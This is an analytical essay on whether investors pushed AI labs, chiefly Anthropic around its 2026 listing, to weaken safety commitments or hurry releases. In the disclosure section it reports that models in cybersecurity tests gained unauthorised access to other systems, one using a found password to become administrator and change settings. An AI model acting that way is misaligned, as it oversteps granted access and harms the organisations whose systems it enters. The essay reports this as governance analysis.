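Formal voting power gives this premise little support at Anthropic. The cloud and chip companies hold non-voting stock, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote public stockholders on every general matter. Zuckerberg and Musk are equally protected from being outvoted by their stockholders. Outside stockholders would also find it hard to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement, which the company filed with its prospectus. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that they can sue under the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year and keep holding them until the case ends.

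Investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next round, sell their shares, or use contract terms that some strategic investors negotiated. Refusal to fund is the best documented of these, and it helped end OpenAI's profit cap. But that episode concerned the investors' own returns and took place in private negotiations with a few large funders. A stock-market listing changes who puts pressure on the company and how they do it.

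#### What a listing adds

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the target range of $70 to $78 reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $119.5 billion total for the month also includes the private sale to chip and cloud companies and, it appears, extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, reached $114.99, and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon.

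A listed company has to publish financial results every quarter, and investors compare them with what they expected. Anthropic faced a similar reaction before it listed, when early reports put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, slightly below the final figure. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz still called it "not good growth", and the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Since even 45% growth in three months can disappoint, the results would probably also disappoint in a quarter when Anthropic held back its best model.

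Private investors also watch revenue, but a company can explain confidentially to a few large funders why a model is late. Once its shares trade publicly, it has to explain the delay to everyone, and it may not want to describe the danger it found, particularly if the description would help attackers.

Listing also lets employees see every day what their stock is worth. Staff at a private company can usually sell stock only when the company arranges a sale, so they may go months without knowing its value. An engineer with $1 million of listed stock can see that a 10% fall has cost $100,000. Employees who own stock are investors too, and they have more influence than most because a lab can't easily replace them. At Anthropic, their votes are also needed to overrule the trust. Some would accept a lower share price for safety, and many presumably joined because of the company's mission. But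 after a listing, all of them can see if a delay lowers the value of their stock, which gives them a reason to dislike delays.

Lawsuits over misleading statements can both strengthen and weaken safety. US law lets investors sue if a company misleads them about something important and they lose money as a result. The rules against fraud also cover private companies, but such cases are far more practical against listed companies, because thousands of people own the stock and anyone can see how far it fell when the truth came out.

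Suppose a lab tells investors that outside experts test every major model before release, then skips the tests. If the model causes serious harm and the shares fall by a fifth, investors who bought after the statement would have a good claim. A lab that had never mentioned outside testing could release the same model without facing that claim. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep specific promises, but also to make fewer of them. Anthropic seems aware that its statements could expose it to lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

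Going public doesn't expose every lab's owner to such suits in the same way. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to send stockholders' claims to mandatory arbitration, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Arbitration is private, so it would produce less public evidence than a trial.

#### Disclosure and independence from large funders

For outsiders who care about safety, the main benefit of a listing is compulsory disclosure. In its prospectus, Anthropic described four models that had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned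 tasks.

Securities law covers harm to the public only where that harm could matter to investors. Chakravorti complains that the prospectus presents every danger as a possible cost to Anthropic, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products do to everyone else. The complaint is fair, though a catastrophe large enough to worry the public would usually matter to stockholders too.

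The day after the filing appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei to ask how the money from the offering would affect the risks and how much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, found no public sign that the letter changed the timetable.

A listing can also reduce the influence of the investors who had the most before it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that access to public markets reduces Anthropic's reliance on Google and Amazon. Thousands of small stockholders can't threaten to withhold chips, and they rarely act together. Google could try to influence a particular release in a private conversation, while public investors are more likely to exert steady pressure for growth, which a determined founder can ignore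 for a while.

#### What Anthropic told its investors

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says it created the trust to help ensure that management "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation", which is a weaker promise than putting safety first. In the risk factors, it acknowledges that its success depends on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

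These warnings help managers who want to delay a model, because an investor who read them before buying shares can hardly claim to have expected the company to always put profit first. They equally help managers who decide not to delay, because Anthropic has also told investors, in effect, that its safety work may not keep up with its models.

Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Its risk factors section is certainly long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If so, the prospect of public investors had already affected what Anthropic said, though not necessarily what it did. But lawyers' caution could have produced much of the same wording.

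### Some safety measures cost revenue or time

Some safety research also makes products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from researchers working on alignment, and it helped turn raw language models into useful assistants. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so investors and safety researchers both want this kind of work.

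The premise holds if even some safety measures are costly, and several plainly are. Sharma describes the release process in Anthropic's filing, under which the company may delay a model, restrict who can use it, or withhold it from general use based on its assessments. Each of these steps loses the company sales, at least for a while.

If a company has quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion and a new model would bring in 20% of that, or $3.36 billion, each month of delay would cost roughly $1.1 billion in revenue.

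| New model's contribution to quarterly revenue | Cost of a one-month delay | Cost of a three-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $0.56 billion | $1.68 billion |
| 20% | $1.12 billion | $3.36 billion |
| 40% | $2.24 billion | $6.72 billion |

The figures are calculated as if the model would sell at its full rate from the first day and sales lost during the delay would never come back. Both assumptions exaggerate the cost, because customers take time to switch and many would keep paying for the older model in the meantime. But some might sign a long contract with a competitor, so one month's delay could cost more than one month's sales.

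Losing $1.1 billion of revenue to a one-month delay could eliminate around 60% of Anthropic's adjusted profit for the third quarter while barely affecting its ability to pay its bills. The loss would be less than 1% of the cash the company had at the end of September. But Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, or about $1.85 billion of profit on a measure that leaves out some costs. Much of Anthropic's computing bill is fixed by contract, so most of the lost revenue would be lost profit.

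A small loss of revenue can lead to a much larger loss of shareholder wealth if the stock price falls. At the offering price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's shares takes about $15 billion off the company's value, or 13 times the cost of the month's delay. Investors might react that strongly if they took the delay as a sign of technical trouble, or they might hardly notice it. On the first day of trading, the company's value fell by more than $350 billion between its peak and mid-afternoon, even though no model had been delayed.

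Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, finance chiefs should estimate the effects of a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what would happen to staff pay. On the 20% assumption, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion, or 2.5% of its September cash, so a lack of money would be a poor reason to refuse such a delay.

### Managers give way

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish because a manager who weakens a safety policy may be responding to investors, competitors or a government, or may think the old policy was wrong.

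It is clearer than it used to be who has to resist the pressure. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Sharma reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. The chief executive also answers to investors for missed revenue. The policy requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the report in one situation, when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

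Competition is the main alternative explanation, and Anthropic favours it. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development under an enforceable agreement among developers worldwide, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The company plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to do so.

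The timing of the June statement counts slightly against the investor argument, because a company anxious to please future stockholders would be unlikely to talk about selling less in the week of its filing. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, since the conditions were unlikely to be met soon, and critics have long accused the company of exaggerating its products' dangers as a form of marketing.

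Competition and investor pressure are also hard to distinguish. A lab that falls behind loses customers, which makes it harder to raise money for the next model. Its managers may say they fear a competitor when they are also worried about failing to raise that money. Investors may ask for speed only because they see a competitor gaining. Even a lab funded entirely by a charity would still risk losing its researchers and its influence on the industry if its models were second-rate.

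Conviction is harder to observe. Many people at these labs believe that cautious developers should stay at the frontier because otherwise careless ones will set the standard. Someone who holds this view could approve a risky release without any pressure from investors. The belief also suits people who own a lot of stock, and they may not know how much the stock affects their judgement. Anthropic's founders reduced this conflict by pledging to give away 80% of their wealth, but a higher share price would still increase the amount they could give.

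Governments can also press for looser restrictions. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A district court largely sided with the company in August 2026. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government had more power to hurt Anthropic than most investors do, and its managers still refused the terms. Investors paid more than the expected price in November even though the dispute was unresolved.

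Managers may also give way to investors before anyone asks. A chief executive who expects a delay to lower the share price might decide against it without hearing from any stockholder, leaving no record of pressure. This version of the argument is believable, because anticipating investors' reactions is a normal part of the job. But it could become impossible to refute, since its supporters can treat the absence of evidence as what they expected to find.

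### Investors who ask for more safety

Some investors have pressed for more caution. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that in October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its offering until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Levine oversees the city's pension funds, which pay for the retirement of more than 750,000 people. In his letter to Amodei, he appealed to returns as much as to the public interest, warning that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could badly damage the share price.

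Anthropic went ahead five weeks later. Levine's $7 million stake had given him publicity but very little leverage. On 15 October, around the time of his appeal, Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the same access as its own staff to assess the risks of its models. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) describes the arrangement as a first step in a plan for outside auditors that Amodei had already proposed in September, with support from Altman and Musk. This suggests that Levine's appeal did not prompt it.

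Levine also wants stockholders to have more power. On 2 November he repeated his warnings and objected to the weak rights Anthropic was offering stockholders, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). In May he and the heads of two other large pension systems, with combined assets of over $1 trillion, had sent a letter making similar objections to Musk's control of SpaceX (New York City Comptroller, *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026)). The letter was about accountability, not AI safety.

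The two requests may conflict. If Anthropic gave public stockholders control of its board, cautious pension funds would gain influence, and so would funds that wanted faster releases. The change would improve safety only if the average stockholder were more careful than the founders and the trust. Nothing about the November offering suggests that stockholders are more careful. Investors had read or heard about the warnings, and their orders still pushed the price above its range. But stockholders' rights would be useful if the founders became reckless, and at SpaceX nobody else could restrain Musk.

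Stockholder proposals are a more routine way to put pressure on a company. A stockholder asks for something, usually a report, and the company puts the request to a vote at its annual meeting. Most of these votes are advisory, so the board can usually ignore even a majority. In 2023 and 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. All of these proposals failed, though the one at Apple received about 37% of the vote, a high share for a proposal that management opposed.

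They also asked for information, not for a limit on what the companies could release. *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Levine pressed the data company Palantir for an independent human rights inquiry. That is closer to an outside check, but it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. No stockholder at a large technology company is known to have filed a proposal to delay a dangerous model. At Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, the founders could defeat such a proposal by themselves.

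These efforts show that investors don't all want the same thing. But they are limited evidence against the argument, because the investors asking for caution have so far had small stakes and few votes, while those with large stakes have mostly kept their opinions private.

### Telling investor influence from competition

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues against Anthropic by pairing each weakening of the company's safety policy with a higher valuation. The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence that investors caused the changes. Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that a policy change in almost any month would have followed an increase. Competitors were also releasing better models throughout the same period, so one could pair the policy changes with those releases just as easily and blame competition instead.

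Better evidence would come from situations in which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | If investors are the main cause | If competition is the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing of weaker policies or hurried releases | Shortly before funding rounds, revenue deadlines or quarterly results | Shortly after a competitor releases a better model |
| Labs that don't need outside money | They keep stricter policies than labs that do | They weaken their policies about as much |
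| A binding agreement to slow down across the industry | Labs short of money still look for ways to release early | Labs restore their earlier commitments |
| Internal records of the decision | Revenue targets, investors' requests, the expected share price | Comparisons with competitors' models and release dates |

Meta retreated from earlier safety commitments even though it has its own profits and Zuckerberg controls it, which is already some evidence on the second row. Investors could still have contributed to similar changes at OpenAI or Anthropic.

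Anthropic's listing will allow a before-and-after comparison, though a poor one. If its delays become shorter or rarer from 2027, the cause could be the stock market, but it could also be stronger competitors, new laws or better testing methods. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would help while OpenAI stays private, because the two face much the same competition.

Internal records would be the most persuasive evidence. SoftBank's published terms are a good model because they specify a sum of money and the change it depended on. The equivalent for a safety decision would be an investor's message asking for an earlier release, or a funding condition that a delay would have broken, together with minutes showing that the decision-makers discussed it and then changed their plan. Anthropic's policy may also produce useful records, because the board and the trust must approve the reasoning whenever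 the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other developers already create. If those approvals became public, outsiders could check which releases Anthropic had defended on competitive grounds at the time and compare their dates with its funding and revenue deadlines.

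## Safety commitments that were changed or tested

There is no public record of an investor asking a frontier lab to weaken a safety commitment and the lab agreeing. The evidence that does exist varies a lot in quality. It also bears on two separate claims: that investors pressed a company, and that the company changed its decision because of them. Evidence for either claim can be:

- documented, if a contract, an official filing, sworn testimony or a named person's statement supports it. SoftBank's published terms meet this standard, though they concerned OpenAI's structure and not its safety policy;
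- reported, if journalists attribute it to people with direct knowledge, whom they usually don't name;
- inferred, if a particular investor had an interest in the decision or a way to affect it, and someone reasons from that. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic connects Anthropic's opposition to rules on verifying customers' identities with the interests of Amazon, presumably because a cloud company would have to do much of the checking;
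- absent, if the only link is that investors in general want revenue.

A grade of "absent" is weak reassurance, because private conversations seldom leave a public trace.

| Commitment | What happened | Evidence that investors pressed | Evidence that they changed the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's compute for long-term safety research | The team reportedly never got it, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | Inferred | Inferred |
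| OpenAI's required safeguards | Since April 2025 OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Anthropic dropped the unilateral version in February 2026 | Inferred | Inferred |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic kept them in 2026 | Reported | None: the limits stayed |

### OpenAI's promise of compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

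The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. It excluded anything the company bought later, so the team's share of OpenAI's total compute could be well below a fifth. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would have been due 20, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company was using 400 units a year by the second year, the team's 5 would have been just over 1% of the total.

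Even so, the team apparently didn't get the compute. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that its compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. It didn't offer a new compute figure. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do".

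No one has reported that Microsoft asked OpenAI to take chips away from the safety team, though it was the investor best placed to press for this. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and it earned money from chips used to serve customers but not from those used to study distant risks.

OpenAI's own growth explains the shortfall about as well. Demand for ChatGPT had exceeded the supply of chips, and product teams wanted the same ones. The team also probably lost its most influential advocate when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. And OpenAI had published no schedule for handing over the compute, so its managers could gradually miss the target without ever deciding to break the promise.

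### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, regardless of what competitors did. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added an exception, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

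Under the conditions OpenAI set, it must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, and OpenAI's safeguards can then do less to reduce it. If a competitor gave away a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, most people stopped by OpenAI's filters could get the same answers elsewhere. This argument is strong if the two models are equally capable but weak if OpenAI's is better, because its filters would still withhold help that the rival's model can't give. The exception also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of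 10 and a rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 as long as it judged that the overall risk would hardly change, since it would still be more protective than the rival.

SoftBank had agreed to invest only two weeks earlier, but none of the agreement's published conditions concerned safeguards. The clause is about competitors, so competition is the obvious explanation for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong free model in January, and Anthropic had given itself a similar exception in October 2024. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and there is no public sign that it has done so.

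### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models' capabilities became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment as covering deployment as well as development. In October 2024 Anthropic restated it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", with an exception for reckless competitors in a footnote.

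The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ most for the most capable models. One threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong case that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. It can carry out all of these substantial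 measures and still release a model for which it can't make the case it recommends.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations.

| Situation | Policy before February 2026 | Policy since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
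| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic invoked the exception | No promise to delay |

When several labs are close in capability, the third situation is the most likely, because one careless competitor is enough to cause it. The exception that Anthropic might once have invoked in a bad situation is now close to the normal rule.

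Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in an announcement the same day. First, it had found capability thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

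Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument has merit, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise is useful mainly because it still binds when keeping it becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had put the earlier safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now disregard any lab's promises.

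Investors had a way to affect the decision through the board. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At the time, preferred stockholders still elected one director. Nobody has published how the directors voted or what they discussed.

Anthropic had also raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. This is only weak evidence for critics who link the policy change to the company's rising value, because Anthropic received the money before publishing the weaker policy. It could still have told investors about the change in advance. Its planned stock market listing gave it a further motive to remove a promise that might one day halt its main product.

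Competition explains the text of the policy better than investor pressure does, because the remaining promises to delay depend on what other developers do and not on revenue. This isn't conclusive, since no company would write in a public safety policy that its investors wanted a change. Another possible cause is the political climate, which Anthropic cited. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect, but this probably didn't cause the change, because the Pentagon was asking for different contract terms and a full rewrite that needed the board's approval must have been under way well before then.

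#### Slowing down only together

Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to slowing AI development in general, as in its June 2026 proposal for an agreement among developers. According to Mowshowitz, its October prospectus makes one exception. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other developers did not, but it would adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if they applied to the whole industry. Its scaling policy favours having outside bodies decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

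A rule for every lab would also reduce pressure from investors. If the law made every lab delay, Anthropic's stockholders couldn't complain that a delay had given customers to OpenAI. The position is equally consistent with Anthropic wanting to be more careful but being unable to do so alone, and with it wanting credit for caution without giving anything up. Outsiders could at least hold it to its promise to match competitors with strong safeguards.

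### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

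The signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark also signed. His Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade in its safety index that summer. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

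The organisers say Anthropic presented self-improving AI to stock market investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

The charge about the pause is correct, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length. The word better describes an earlier edit, on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had first applied the standard that same month. It reasoned that the threats in question didn't depend much on the few employees who could steal a model.

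Both sides of the argument over Anthropic's lobbying have some support. Anthropic takes some credit for laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. The Effective Altruism Forum critic says Anthropic fought stronger provisions, such as enforcement before any harm has occurred. Both can be true, since a company can favour disclosure rules while opposing rules that would let a regulator stop it.

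The charge that Anthropic is racing depends on whether its progress makes rivals hurry. If it does, Anthropic is adding to the danger it describes. But if other labs would build self-improving AI just as soon without Anthropic, it can warn about the technology and build it without contradiction. The signatories assume that Anthropic's progress makes rivals hurry but don't argue for this in their short text.

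Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher said it was "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and to its scaling policy. The Future of Life Institute's grades support the claim that Anthropic's safeguards are strong compared with other labs'. But the signatories question whether even the best safeguards in the industry are good enough, and a comparison between labs can't settle that. The scaling policy is also a weaker defence than it was before February.

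None of this is evidence that investors made Anthropic less safe. The signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, which implies that investors value that reputation. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the danger was "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His complaint is about the founders' convictions and would apply even if they owned the whole company.

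### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the government from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

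In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Defence officials said the prohibitions were unnecessary because the uses in question were already illegal. If so, the Pentagon would have lost nothing by keeping them, but the wording matters where the law is unclear or could change. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of Americans from a data broker. The Pentagon's terms would let it use Claude to analyse them, but Anthropic's might not. OpenAI, which signed its own deal on 27 February, said it had the same red lines and that its agreement included them.

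After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Hegseth also said that every government contractor would have to stop using Claude in any part of its business. Anthropic said he had no authority to demand this.

This wider threat alarmed investors. The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was then running at about $19 billion. Businesses provided about 80% of that, or roughly $15 billion. Losing a tenth of the business revenue would have cost $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the contract's full value.

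#### What investors asked for

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) is the main evidence of pressure. Seven people told Reuters that investors had told Anthropic's executives they supported the company and wanted a solution with the Pentagon. Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

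Investors urged Anthropic to end the dispute, but Reuters did not report that any of them asked Amodei to drop the two prohibitions. Their talks focused on avoiding a ban that would apply to all Pentagon contractors. Some were annoyed with Amodei's manner, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he couldn't be seen to give in, since that would alienate employees and the customers who had chosen Anthropic because of its stand.

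Investors who spoke publicly were just as divided. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports the views of six of Anthropic's roughly 270 investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the position to help Anthropic, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Telling a journalist that a chief executive is wrong doesn't necessarily mean an investor tried to change the decision.

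Amazon's role is harder to interpret. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the dispute came up when Jassy met Hegseth, and that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. Amazon sells a great deal to the government, so it had its own reasons not to argue. But on 4 March, a trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about such designations. We can infer little from other investors' silence, since one told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing.

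#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic kept both prohibitions. Amodei told investors in early March that the company would keep looking for a solution. Anthropic continued some talks with the Pentagon and also went to court.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the wider measures. She found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it couldn't punish Anthropic for refusing its terms by targeting the company's unrelated business.

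In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation that rests on a different law, from 2018. This designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably rehear the case.

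Anthropic kept its commitment despite the reported pressure from investors. Amodei's convictions are the simplest explanation, but the refusal also had commercial benefits. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had a record day for new users. The company could not have counted on these benefits when it refused on 26 February, although it could have expected its employees to approve.

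Investors also had little leverage over Anthropic that week, because it had just raised $30 billion and the investors who wanted a settlement disagreed about what it should concede.

Within three days, and with the same managers and investors, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its scaling policy and kept its limits on military use. Nobody has reported that investors pressed for the first decision, but they were looking for a way out of the fight with the Pentagon when Anthropic made the second. Pausing could have let competitors overtake the company, whereas the military limits put sales at risk but did not slow its research. This suggests that competition was the stronger influence. However, journalists were asking investors about the Pentagon that week, and few had any reason to ask them about the scaling policy.

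## Release timing: what hurried or delayed a model

A lab can keep every promise in its safety framework and still rush the tests that the framework requires. Investors who want revenue have more reason to care about a release date than about the wording of a policy. Court records contain one message in which an investor asks a lab for an earlier release date, but for a subscription plan rather than a model.

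### How a lab sets the date

When a model finishes training, staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and try to get around its safeguards. They give their results to a safety group, which advises whoever decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, although the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, according to Stokel-Walker. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Sharma says the company's Frontier Red Team analyses before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers. No outside investor has a formal role in either process.

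While a model is in development, other staff plan around its release date. They schedule a launch event, promise delivery to customers, reserve chips and watch for rivals' releases. Testing comes near the end, so delays in earlier stages often shorten it. Suppose a lab plans six weeks of tests before a launch on 15 May. If training finishes five weeks late and the launch date stays fixed, the testers have one week.

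### Microsoft's early use of GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft later told the British government that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. But Microsoft had already tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had done this without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied the claim, then confirmed it.

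Fortune (2023) found complaints about Microsoft's Bing chatbot from users in India dating from November 2022, months before its wider launch. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian tests or what it had learned from them. OpenAI also urged Microsoft not to launch the chatbot too early, according to the Lokmat Times's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

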